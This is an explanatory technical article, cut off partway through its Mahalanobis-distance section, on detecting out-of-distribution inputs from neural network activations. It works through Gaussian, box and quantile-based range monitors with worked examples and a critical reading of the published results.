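# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs from the Range of a Neural Network's Activations

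## Activations, their normal ranges and out-of-distribution inputs

A neural network that classifies images assigns every image to one of the classes it learned in training, even if the image belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying, while the network is in use, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. One family of methods does this using the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons output. An engineer runs the trained network on normal data, records the activations, and summarises them by their average and spread. The method then flags any later input whose activations are far from the average relative to the spread.

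Such tests need little computation and don't change the network. Much of the interest in them comes from transport. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues wrote *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* with automated driving in mind. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried a related test on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

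### From pixels to activations

One of the networks Hashemi and colleagues used in their experiments is small enough to serve as an example. Its inputs come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The early layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons follow, and the output layer has one neuron per class. One version was trained only on the digits 0 to 5, so it has six output neurons and cannot classify a 7 correctly.

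A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get its pre-activation. Training sets the weights and constants, which don't change afterwards. The neuron applies a non-linear function to the pre-activation, and the result is its activation. In this network the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, its weights are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, and its constant is zero. The pre-activation is 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the activation is also 0.3. If the last weight were −0.8, the pre-activation would be −1.3 and the activation would be 0.

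Each image therefore produces 40 activations in the 40-neuron layer. Their ordered list is the layer's feature vector for that image, which one can picture as a point in 40-dimensional space. The output layer turns this vector into six scores. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all six, which makes the final values positive and makes them add up to 1. People read these values as probabilities. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

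### The normal range of one neuron

Suppose five images of a 3 produce activations of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 in one neuron of the 40-neuron layer. (A real monitor would use thousands of images.) The mean, μ, is the sum of the values divided by their number, here 1.2. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, here about 0.28. If a new image produces an activation of 2.6, that value is (2.6 − 1.2) / 0.28, or about 5, standard deviations above the mean. Statisticians call this number a z-score.

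Whether a z-score of 5 is unusual depends on how the normal values spread around their mean. The usual assumption is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which the density of values at a is proportional to exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²). The mean μ and standard deviation σ determine the whole curve. About 68.3% of a Gaussian lies within one standard deviation of the mean, 95.4% within two and 99.7% within three. Under this assumption, fewer than one in a million normal images would have a z-score of 5 or more.

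These shares hold for a Gaussian but not in general. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, we can guarantee only that at least 75% of the values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Even when a Gaussian fits perfectly, that interval leaves out 4.6% of normal values. Across 40 neurons, a normal image therefore has nearly two activations outside their intervals on average, so a range test, which checks each neuron against its own interval, cannot treat every such activation as a sign of an out-of-distribution input.

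### Kinds of unfamiliar input

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) formally defines the problem using a distribution P, from which the training images come, and some other distribution Q. An image from P is in-distribution and an image from Q is OOD, and the detector has to decide which distribution a given image came from. The definition depends on where an image comes from, not how it looks, so it separates four cases that are easy to confuse.

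An outlier can belong to the training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the classic definition of an outlier, an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample, to 1969. For example, one MNIST writer's 4 could be so slanted that hardly any other 4 resembles it. It is rare but comes from the same source as the other digits, so an out-of-distribution detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

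A new class is the plainest kind of OOD input, such as a 7 shown to the network trained on 0 to 5. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this semantic shift and describe it as the main concern of the field. Outside the laboratory the new class may be a dog. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, cite a network that labels street scenes and has no category for the dog that crosses the road. (Confusingly, they keep "semantic shift" for odd members of known classes, such as an overturned truck.)

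A change of style doesn't change the label, so a heavily blurred 3 is still a 3. This is called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that encounters familiar objects at night. It is less clear that a detector should flag these inputs, since the network may well classify them correctly, and much other research tries to make sure that it does.

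Last, there are in-distribution inputs that the network misclassifies, such as a tidy 5, by a writer in the training set, that it labels a 3. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as in-distribution as any image can be.

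Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For the digit network, a 7 is near OOD because it shares pen strokes with the training digits, while a photograph of a shoe is far OOD.

The boundary between normal and OOD inputs is vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test photographs step by step, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but the definition doesn't specify at which step the photographs became OOD. Researchers mostly avoid the question by treating one dataset's test images as normal and images from a different dataset, or artificially damaged copies of them, as OOD.

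The difference between an OOD input and a misclassified one matters more in practice. Guérin and colleagues used known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measured what share of the network's errors it would catch. When the OOD inputs were new classes, the median was below 93%. The remaining errors were on ordinary test images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by design. With style changes and deliberate attacks, the share was lower, and the detector also rejected many inputs that the network had classified correctly. Dario and colleagues add that a foreign input and a normal input that the network has misprocessed can both trigger an alarm based on internal values, and the alarm alone can't be used to tell them apart. They would rather judge such detectors by the errors they catch. That seems right for a deployed system, but most published results measure OOD detection.

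### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

Low confidence is the warning sign that takes the least computation to check, but a network can be very confident about out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave an MNIST classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and its confidence was between 0.95 and 1 for about 4,000 of them.

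Part of the cause is the softmax step. Its outputs must add up to 1 over the known classes, so they cannot show that an input belongs to none of them. Softmax also exaggerates differences between scores. With six classes, a score that leads each of the other five by 5 becomes a probability of about 97%, and a lead of 10 becomes 99.98%.

The rest of the cause is the ReLU. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, the neurons eventually stop switching between zero and positive, and from then on the whole network is a single linear formula plus a constant. The class scores then change linearly, so the gap between the top two grows without limit (unless their slopes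 are equal) and softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one remedy, which is to add an extra class whose score overtakes all the others far from the training data. Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and the result explains the general tendency better than it explains the confidence on any particular shoe image.

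Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that confidence still ranks inputs fairly well. Given a random digit and a random noise image, their classifier was more confident about the digit 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues improved detection by rescaling the scores before the softmax step and slightly changing each input. In one comparison, this cut the share of foreign images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, they tuned the method on 1,000 images from each foreign dataset, which isn't possible when the foreign inputs can't be foreseen.

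Looking at hidden activations is useful because confidence reduces 40 activations to six scores and the six scores to one number, losing much of the information. For example, the scores of the runaway inputs can only grow without limit if some activations in the layer before them grow too, so the inputs that drive confidence to 1 also drive those neurons far outside their normal range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, give confident mistakes as their reason for monitoring hidden neurons. Internal activity can also be too low. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look valid and produce a confident output while the internal features that the output should depend on stay inactive.

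### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 normal images and 1,000 OOD images, and flags 50 of the normal ones and 700 of the others. Its detection rate, the share of OOD inputs flagged, is 70%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs flagged, is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers both and a looser one raises both, so neither means much without the other. Two common measures deal with this:

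- The miss rate at 5% false alarms fixes the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and reports the share of OOD inputs that pass with them. In the example it is 30%. Lower is better.
- The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 90% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for noise against digits is an AUROC of 0.90.

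Papers usually print the miss rate as "FPR95" or "FPR at 95% TPR", for false positive rate and true positive rate, and here a reader can go badly astray. In medicine or security a "positive" is the thing one is looking for. Liang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, like many others in the field, call the normal inputs positive. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector let through, which most people would call a miss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use the words the other way round. For the detector above:

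| Term | If normal inputs are "positive" | If OOD inputs are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | normal inputs accepted: 95% | OOD inputs flagged: 70% |
| False positive rate | OOD inputs accepted: 30% | normal inputs flagged: 5% |
| "FPR95" | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of normal inputs pass | normal inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are caught |

The two versions of FPR95 can give similar numbers while measuring different errors. For plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report in one comparison that 34.7% of foreign images were let through, while Hendrycks and colleagues report that an average of 34.9% of normal images were stopped. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it is the same whichever group is called positive. The definition of "false-alarm rate" can also vary. In the digit experiments, Hashemi and colleagues word theirs as a share of all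 flagged inputs, which for the detector above would be 50 out of 750, or 6.7%, rather than the 5% given by the usual definition.

### The argument in four premises

Anyone who trusts an alarm from activation ranges is relying on four premises.

1. Unfamiliar inputs move the activations. An image from another source has to produce values in the monitored layer that normal images seldom produce. If some 7 ends up with nearly the same feature vector as an ordinary 1, no summary of that layer can separate them.
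2. A mean and a spread describe normal activations. Hashemi and colleagues assume this openly when they treat each neuron's values as roughly Gaussian. Picture a neuron whose activation is close to 0 for half of the normal images and close to 4 for the other half. Its mean is 2, a value that no normal image produces, and the test would rate a 2 as perfectly ordinary.
3. Distance from the mean ranks how unusual an input is. A test has to boil many neurons down to one score, and a higher score has to go with a lower chance that the input is normal. Accurate means and spreads for the single neurons do not secure that.
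4. A threshold set on normal data holds in use. The engineer picks the threshold on a calibration set, normal inputs held back for the purpose, so that perhaps 5% of them raise an alarm. The 5% carries over only while later normal inputs resemble the calibration set. A new camera could double it without a single new class in view.

We can test the second premise with normal data alone, and also the fourth as long as nothing changes. The first and third premises also concern inputs that nobody has collected yet, so a detector can keep its false-alarm rate at exactly 5% for months and still miss most out-of-distribution inputs.

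## Testing each neuron against its own range

The simplest detector built on these premises stores an interval of normal values for every neuron and counts how many of a new input's activations fall inside their intervals. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues published a version called the Gaussian monitor, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each neuron.

### The Gaussian monitor step by step

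The engineer runs labelled training images through the trained network and sorts the activations by class. For each class and monitored neuron, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and store the interval from μ − kσ to μ + kσ. Hashemi and colleagues set k to 2, so an interval holds about 95% of the values if they are Gaussian. In the network trained on the digits 0 to 5, the 40-neuron layer needs 6 × 40 = 240 intervals, or 480 stored numbers. The neuron from the earlier example had a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.28 for images of a 3, so its interval for that class runs from about 0.63 to 1.77.

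Each class has its own intervals because a neuron can respond very differently to different classes. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for images of a 1, which gives an interval from 0 to 0.4 for that class. An activation of 1.2 would be very unusual for a 1, even if it is normal for a 3. A single interval for all digits would have to cover both ranges, so it would not flag a 1 that produced an activation of 1.2.

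Checking a new image takes four steps:

1. The network classifies the image, say as a 1, and the monitor records the 40 activations.
2. The monitor looks up the 40 intervals for the class 1.
3. It counts the activations that lie inside their intervals. Each of these is a "vote" for accepting the image.
4. If the vote count is below a threshold, the monitor flags the image.

Suppose the network classifies an image of a 7 as a 1. If only 27 of the image's activations are inside the intervals for a 1 and the threshold is 36, the monitor flags the image. When the monitor covers several layers, each layer has its own threshold, and a vote count below the threshold in any layer raises an alarm.

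The monitor has to use the intervals of the predicted class because the true class of a new image is unknown. If the network mistakes an ordinary 5 for a 3, the monitor compares the 5 with the training 3s and may well flag it. This flag is a false alarm by the definition of OOD detection, but it is still useful to anyone relying on the network because the prediction is wrong.

### Why the test counts votes

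A stricter rule would accept an image only if every activation lies inside its interval. Normal images would seldom pass, because on average nearly two of their 40 activations are out of range. If the neurons are independent and Gaussian, each activation is in range with probability 0.9545, and all N are in range with probability 0.9545^N. For 40 neurons, that is 15.5%. The network that Hashemi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has hidden layers of 84 and 240 neurons, for which the formula gives 2.0% and about 1 in 70,000, so the rule would reject almost every normal image.

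Real neurons are neither independent nor exactly Gaussian, but the problem also appears in practice. In a follow-up paper, *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues note that the activations are rarely all in range at once. Even an image that helped to set the intervals can fail the strict rule.

Another option is to keep the strict rule and widen the intervals. Under the same assumptions, 95% of normal images have all 40 activations in range if k is 3.22, and all 240 if k is 3.70. But wide intervals hide small changes. If an OOD image shifts each of the 40 activations by one standard deviation, on top of their usual variation, the strict rule with k = 3.22 flags it only 41% of the time. A monitor that uses k = 2 and flags any image with 35 or fewer activations in range flags the shifted image 79% of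 the time, and it falsely flags 3.4% of normal images.

Voting does worse when only a few activations change. If an image pushes one activation ten standard deviations from its mean and leaves the other 39 unchanged, it loses only one vote, which is too common to flag it, while the strict rule with wide intervals flags it every time. Voting also ignores how far an activation lies outside its interval, so 2.1 and 21 standard deviations count the same. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether unfamiliar images shift many activations slightly or a few by a lot, and that can't be determined by arithmetic.

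### When neurons vary together

Neurons in one layer receive the same inputs, so their activations are correlated. The correlation changes how much the vote count varies from one normal image to the next, but not the average count, which is 0.9545 × N for Gaussian neurons.

Write p for the probability that one activation is in range, and ρ for the average correlation between the votes of two neurons. The variance of the vote count is

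N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

With independent neurons, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. A small ρ has a large effect because (N − 1) multiplies it:

| | 40 neurons | 240 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average vote count | 38.2 | 229.1 |
| Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation, ρ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

A vote correlation of 0.1 is small. Two Gaussian neurons reach it when their activations have a correlation of about 0.43. A correlation of −0.43 has the same effect, because an input still loses both votes when the two activations leave their intervals on opposite sides.

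Correlation between neurons can raise the share of normal images that pass the strict rule. In the extreme case where all 40 activations rise and fall together, they are either all in range or all out of range, and 95.4% of normal images pass. For jointly Gaussian neurons, 15.5% is the lowest possible share, by Šidák's inequality. But correlation also produces more normal images with very low vote counts. In a simple model with ρ = 0.1 (the beta-binomial distribution), 13.5% of normal images get 35 votes or fewer, four times the share for independent neurons. An engineer who used the independence formula to set this threshold would get four times as many false alarms as planned. The safe way to set the threshold is to run normal images through the network and count their votes.

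Correlation also limits how much extra neurons help. With independent neurons, going from 40 to 240 cuts the standard deviation from 3.3% of the neurons to 1.3%, so a much smaller drop in votes would stand out. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation falls only from 7.3% to 6.7%, and adding more neurons with the same correlation would never bring it below 6.6%.

### Boxes from the smallest to the largest value

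The Gaussian monitor was a response to an older design from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), in which each neuron's interval runs from the smallest to the largest value it produced in training. The older design also uses the strict rule. The intervals of two neurons form a rectangle, and those of 40 neurons form a 40-dimensional box.

For each class, the method takes the feature vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly and divides them into clusters. It uses k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average, and keeps adding clusters until another one barely improves the fit. It then builds a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new image if its feature vector lies inside at least one box of the predicted class.

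Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor would reject (0.05, 0.30), which is just outside the box. It would accept (0.04, 0.39), a corner of the box, although no training input combined two such high values. Within a box, the test ignores correlation between neurons, as the Gaussian monitor does. Using a separate box for each cluster captures some of that correlation. For the earlier example of a neuron that is always close to either 0 or 4, two boxes can exclude the value 2, which an interval around the mean would accept.

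The strict rule works here because the intervals are wide. A box monitor never rejects an image that helped to build it. If the box is built from m training images, the chance that a given activation of a new normal image falls outside its interval is at most 2/(m + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. Each MNIST digit has roughly 6,000 training images, so with one box per digit and 40 neurons, at most 1.3% of new normal images would fall outside. With 900 images and 240 neurons, however, the same bound allows an average of up to 0.53 activations outside their intervals per new normal image. Henzinger and colleagues had too few images with GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. They used fewer clusters and made every box 10% larger.

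The monitor can miss small changes when its intervals are wide. Among 6,000 Gaussian values, the largest is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the box is nearly twice as wide as the Gaussian monitor's interval. The bounds also depend on the most extreme training images. A single badly scanned digit can stretch the intervals of many neurons, and further training data can enlarge the boxes but never shrink them. Henzinger and colleagues regard this growth as convergence, because false alarms disappear once new normal images stop enlarging the boxes. They simulated it by adding the known classes' test images to the boxes, which eliminated the false alarms and often barely affected detection. This result is encouraging, but they counted the false alarms on the same images they had added to the boxes.

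More elaborate shapes did not help. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron. Octagons add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, which cut off corners such as (0.04, 0.39). On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more new classes than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Because the number of layers differed, this comparison tests computing time as much as shape.

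### Intervals from quantiles

A third way to set the interval is to cut off a fixed share of the normal values at each end. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses the 1% and 99% quantiles, the values below which 1% and 99% of a neuron's normal outputs lie. In some tests it uses 0.1% and 99.9% instead. The anomaly score is the number of neurons across all monitored layers whose outputs fall outside their intervals.

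The 1% and 99% quantiles of a neuron's activations on normal images leave out 2% of those activations by construction, whatever the shape of their distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian, these quantiles lie 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles lie 3.09 away. Unlike the smallest and largest values, quantiles hardly change when a few odd images get into the data.

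| | Gaussian monitor | Box monitor | RangeAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | mean ± 2 standard deviations | smallest to largest value in a cluster | 1% to 99% quantile, or 0.1% to 99.9% |
| Separate intervals per class | yes | yes, often several boxes | no |
| Values left out of the data used to fit it | 4.6% if Gaussian | none | 2%, or 0.2% |
| Accepts an input if | enough activations are in range | all activations are in one box | few enough are out of range |

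RangeAD also ignores classes and gives each neuron one interval for all normal data. This makes the intervals wider, so the test no longer treats an activation typical of a 3 as abnormal in an image classified as a 1. But each interval is based on more data, and a wrong prediction can't make the test use the wrong set of intervals.

Some networks don't predict a single class for each image. In their follow-up, Hashemi and colleagues adapted the Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, which finds and labels many objects in one street scene. A pedestrian might occupy a small corner of the image and affect few neurons, so intervals for "images with pedestrians" would mostly describe the rest of the street. They therefore used one interval per neuron, based on 500 images from Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset on which PolyYolo was trained, and set the threshold so that about 5% of normal images would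 raise an alarm.

Using the last hidden layer, the monitor flagged 3 of 100 new Cityscapes images and all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. KITTI, like Cityscapes, shows a German city from a car, so the perfect score there largely reflects a change of camera and style. The monitor flagged 91 of 100 Cityscapes images with moderate artificial noise but only 7 of 100 with weaker noise, even though the weaker noise made PolyYolo miss many objects. The monitor therefore seems less useful for warning of PolyYolo's mistakes than for detecting images from other datasets.

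### The 2021 comparison with boxes

Hashemi and colleagues compared their monitor with the box monitor on four datasets: MNIST, F-MNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes. They followed the set-up of Henzinger and colleagues. For each dataset they trained one network on the first two classes, another on the first three, and so on, and used images from the remaining classes as OOD inputs. Both monitors covered all the fully connected hidden layers.

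The box monitor outputs only yes or no, so its false-alarm rate is fixed once the boxes are built, while the Gaussian monitor's depends on the threshold applied to its vote count. To compare them fairly, Hashemi and colleagues chose a new threshold in every experiment so that the two monitors had similar false-alarm rates, then compared their detection rates. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate mostly matched or exceeded the box monitor's, and it was clearly higher on CIFAR-10.

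The paper describes the false-alarm rate unusually, as the share of flagged inputs that are normal, which may make the comparison unfair. Suppose the boxes flag 600 OOD images and 150 normal ones, while the Gaussian monitor flags 800 and 200. Both have a false-alarm rate of 20% by this definition, but the Gaussian monitor raises a third more false alarms. If the experiments used this definition, part of the Gaussian monitor's lead may come from a looser threshold.

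The same definition makes the rates hard to compare across experiments, because they depend on the proportion of test images that are OOD. The paper's scale for false alarms on CIFAR-10 runs from 20% to 90%, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a monitor flags most normal images. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of normal images and 70% of OOD images. If the network knows nine of the ten classes, the test set has 9,000 normal images and 1,000 OOD images, so 900 of the monitor's 1,600 alarms are false, or 56%. If the network knows only two classes, the same monitor flags 200 normal images and 5,600 OOD images, and its rate is 3.4%.

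Hashemi and colleagues report that both monitors occasionally have low detection rates and high false-alarm rates. They call this a problem for industrial use and ask for stronger methods. They were also surprised that a test of separate neurons could perform about as well as boxes that reflect some of the correlation between neurons. They explain this by arguing that tolerating outliers through voting matters more than modelling correlation. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two monitors also differ in the width of their intervals and in their use of clusters.

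### How RangeAD performed

Hinkamp and colleagues separated two of these differences by counting out-of-range neurons in every case and changing only how they drew the intervals. Bounds at or near the extreme quantiles gave an AUROC close to 0.8, as did bounds based on the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the data. Bounds slightly or far beyond the smallest and largest values gave at most 0.76. Wide intervals therefore made detection somewhat less accurate even with voting, although the box monitor's own intervals, which are separate for each class and cluster, would be narrower than these.

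The wide bounds had the lowest false-alarm rate when the test flagged any input with more than 10% of its neurons out of range. The quartile bounds had a much higher false-alarm rate than the quantile bounds. This is expected, at least for Gaussian neurons, because the widest quartile bounds in the experiment lie only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean and leave out about 6% of in-distribution values. If the neurons are correlated, many in-distribution inputs will have more than 10% of their neurons out of range.

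RangeAD's main test used tables of numbers, not images. Hinkamp and colleagues selected 12 datasets with at least 30 columns and several normal classes, on which their classifiers were at least 70% accurate. They trained networks with hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons, and used the pre-activations of the first two hidden layers. With the worst of the three sizes, RangeAD had an average AUROC of 0.79. The best of 18 rival methods, an autoencoder, averaged 0.76. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and a poor reproduction is taken as a sign of an anomaly. RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds per test set, roughly a hundredth of the autoencoder's time. This excludes the time to run the classifier, which is reasonable if the classifier is running anyway.

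A lead of 0.03 across 12 datasets is modest, and RangeAD had an advantage because its network had learned from class labels, while the other methods had only the normal data. Requiring 70% accuracy also limited the comparison to datasets on which the network had learned something useful.

Yet training mattered less than one would expect. Hinkamp and colleagues measured the AUROC before training, when the network's weights were still random, and it was already higher than that of almost all the rivals. Training then raised it further. This is probably partly because even a random neuron combines many columns into one weighted sum. In a table of houses, for example, one entry might have a huge floor area and a single room. Each value is common on its own, but a neuron with a positive weight for area and a negative weight for rooms would produce an extreme number. A few hundred random sums will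 catch many such combinations.

Hinkamp and colleagues conclude that RangeAD would probably work even if the network's task had nothing to do with the anomalies. That seems plausible for tables like these. A random network achieved most of the detection performance on them, so good results there are weak evidence for the interesting form of the first premise, that a network's learned features reveal unfamiliar inputs.

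As the size of the hidden layers increased from 10 to 3,000 neurons, the AUROC rose steeply, peaked at 750 neurons per layer and then fell slightly, although the classifier's accuracy kept rising. A plateau is expected when the neurons' votes are correlated, because additional neurons increasingly duplicate the information in the others, but this doesn't account for the slight fall.

Hinkamp and colleagues also tried images and sound. For images they used Swin-v2, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They monitored 17,664 neurons and set the intervals with 100,000 ImageNet test images. The OOD images were photographs of space and optical illusions involving animals. For sound they trained a network on recordings of city noise without the gunshots, and then used the gunshots as OOD inputs. This network was only about 65%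 accurate on the normal classes. The table gives the AUROC for RangeAD with 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles and for three rivals:

| OOD inputs | RangeAD | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Space photographs | 0.959 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Both together | 0.970 | 0.660 | 0.427 | 0.683 |
| Gunshots | 0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

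Isolation Forest scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data, and DeepSVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point. On the illusions, Isolation Forest was slightly better than RangeAD. On the space photographs, it was no better than guessing. The autoencoder was much worse than guessing on the space photographs, rating them as more normal than ordinary photographs, probably because a mostly black image is easy to reproduce. Because of memory limits, the autoencoder and DeepSVDD also learned from only a tenth of the 100,000 images. RangeAD's advantage is that it did well on all of these inputs, but the competing methods were weak, and the space photographs are far OOD.

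### Had the network already seen the normal images?

The image test has a further problem. Hinkamp and colleagues used all of Imagenette, including its training part, as normal test images. Imagenette consists of images from ten easily classified classes of ImageNet, the collection on which Swin-v2 was trained, so it matters which part of ImageNet they come from.

Judging by the published image counts, nearly all the "normal" inputs in the test were images on which the network had been trained. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images for Imagenette, 13,394 in all. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so Imagenette's ten classes can include at most 500 of them. ImageNet's test images are an unlikely source, because ImageNet (2012) planned to release them without the labels needed to pick out ten classes. That leaves at least 12,894 images,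 or 96%, from ImageNet's training set. This matches an older split of Imagenette in TensorFlow's catalogue, which has exactly 12,894 training and 500 validation images.

This matters because networks treat such images differently. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on test images that had near-duplicates in its training data than on other test images. Their activations also differ. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024) describes an attack that compares activations for training images and other images, layer by layer, and picks out the neurons whose activations best separate the two groups. According to *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), such attacks work best with access to the last layers and get stronger the longer the network trains.

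If training images produce more typical activations than new ones, fewer neurons fall outside their intervals, and the AUROC comes out too high. The choice of ten easy classes would also raise it. Only RangeAD could benefit from the network having been trained on the images, since the three other methods didn't use the network. Training might instead lower the AUROC by making some neurons respond unusually strongly to training images, since the intervals came from ImageNet test images, which the network hadn't seen.

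The error is probably small for the space photographs, which differ so much from ordinary ones that a slight change in the normal scores would hardly matter. It could be much larger for near-OOD inputs. The tests on tables and sound don't have this problem because Hinkamp and colleagues trained those networks themselves and kept separate test data. The 500 validation images in Imagenette's older split would have provided a clean test for images.

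## Testing a whole layer with the Mahalanobis distance

A range test checks each neuron separately, so it accepts any combination of activations that are each within range. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, also accounts for correlations between neurons and gives one number for the whole layer.

### A box and an ellipse

Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 on normal images, so their activations usually rise and fall together. One new image produces activations of (1.5, 1.5), measured in standard deviations from each neuron's mean, and another produces (1.5, −1.5). All four values are within two standard deviations of the mean, so a range test treats the images alike.

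The second image is still very unusual. On normal images, the difference between the two neurons has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. The second image's difference of 3 is therefore about 6.7 standard deviations from zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2.4 for the first image and 45 for the second. If the activations are Gaussian, about 31% of normal images are farther from the mean than the first image, but only about one in six billion is farther than the second.

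The two intervals form a square, while the points at a given Mahalanobis distance form an ellipse stretched along the line where both activations rise together. The ellipse that contains 95% of normal images extends 3.4 from the centre along this line and 0.8 across it, and has about half the area of the square. It excludes the corner containing (1.5, −1.5) but extends past the square at both ends, so it accepts an image at (2.2, 2.2) even though both activations are outside their intervals.

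### The formula and its diagonal version

For a layer of N neurons, let x be the feature vector of a new input and μ the mean feature vector of normal inputs. The covariance matrix Σ is an N × N table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal. The entry for two different neurons is their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

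D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. For two neurons with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²). The first image gives (4.5 − 4.05) / 0.19 = 2.4 and the second gives (4.5 + 4.05) / 0.19 = 45.

The formula is easier to understand after a rotation. Any covariance matrix has N perpendicular directions, its principal components, along which the normal data are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and yᵢ is how far the new input lies from the mean in that direction, then

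D²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N.

In the example, the two directions are "both up" and "one up, one down", with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Each image lies entirely along one of them, with y² = 4.5, and dividing by 1.9 or 0.1 gives the two squared distances. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance after "whitening", a transformation that removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of one. For a Gaussian, the density at x is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so a larger distance means a less likely input.

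The diagonal Mahalanobis distance ignores the correlations and simply adds up the squared z-scores:

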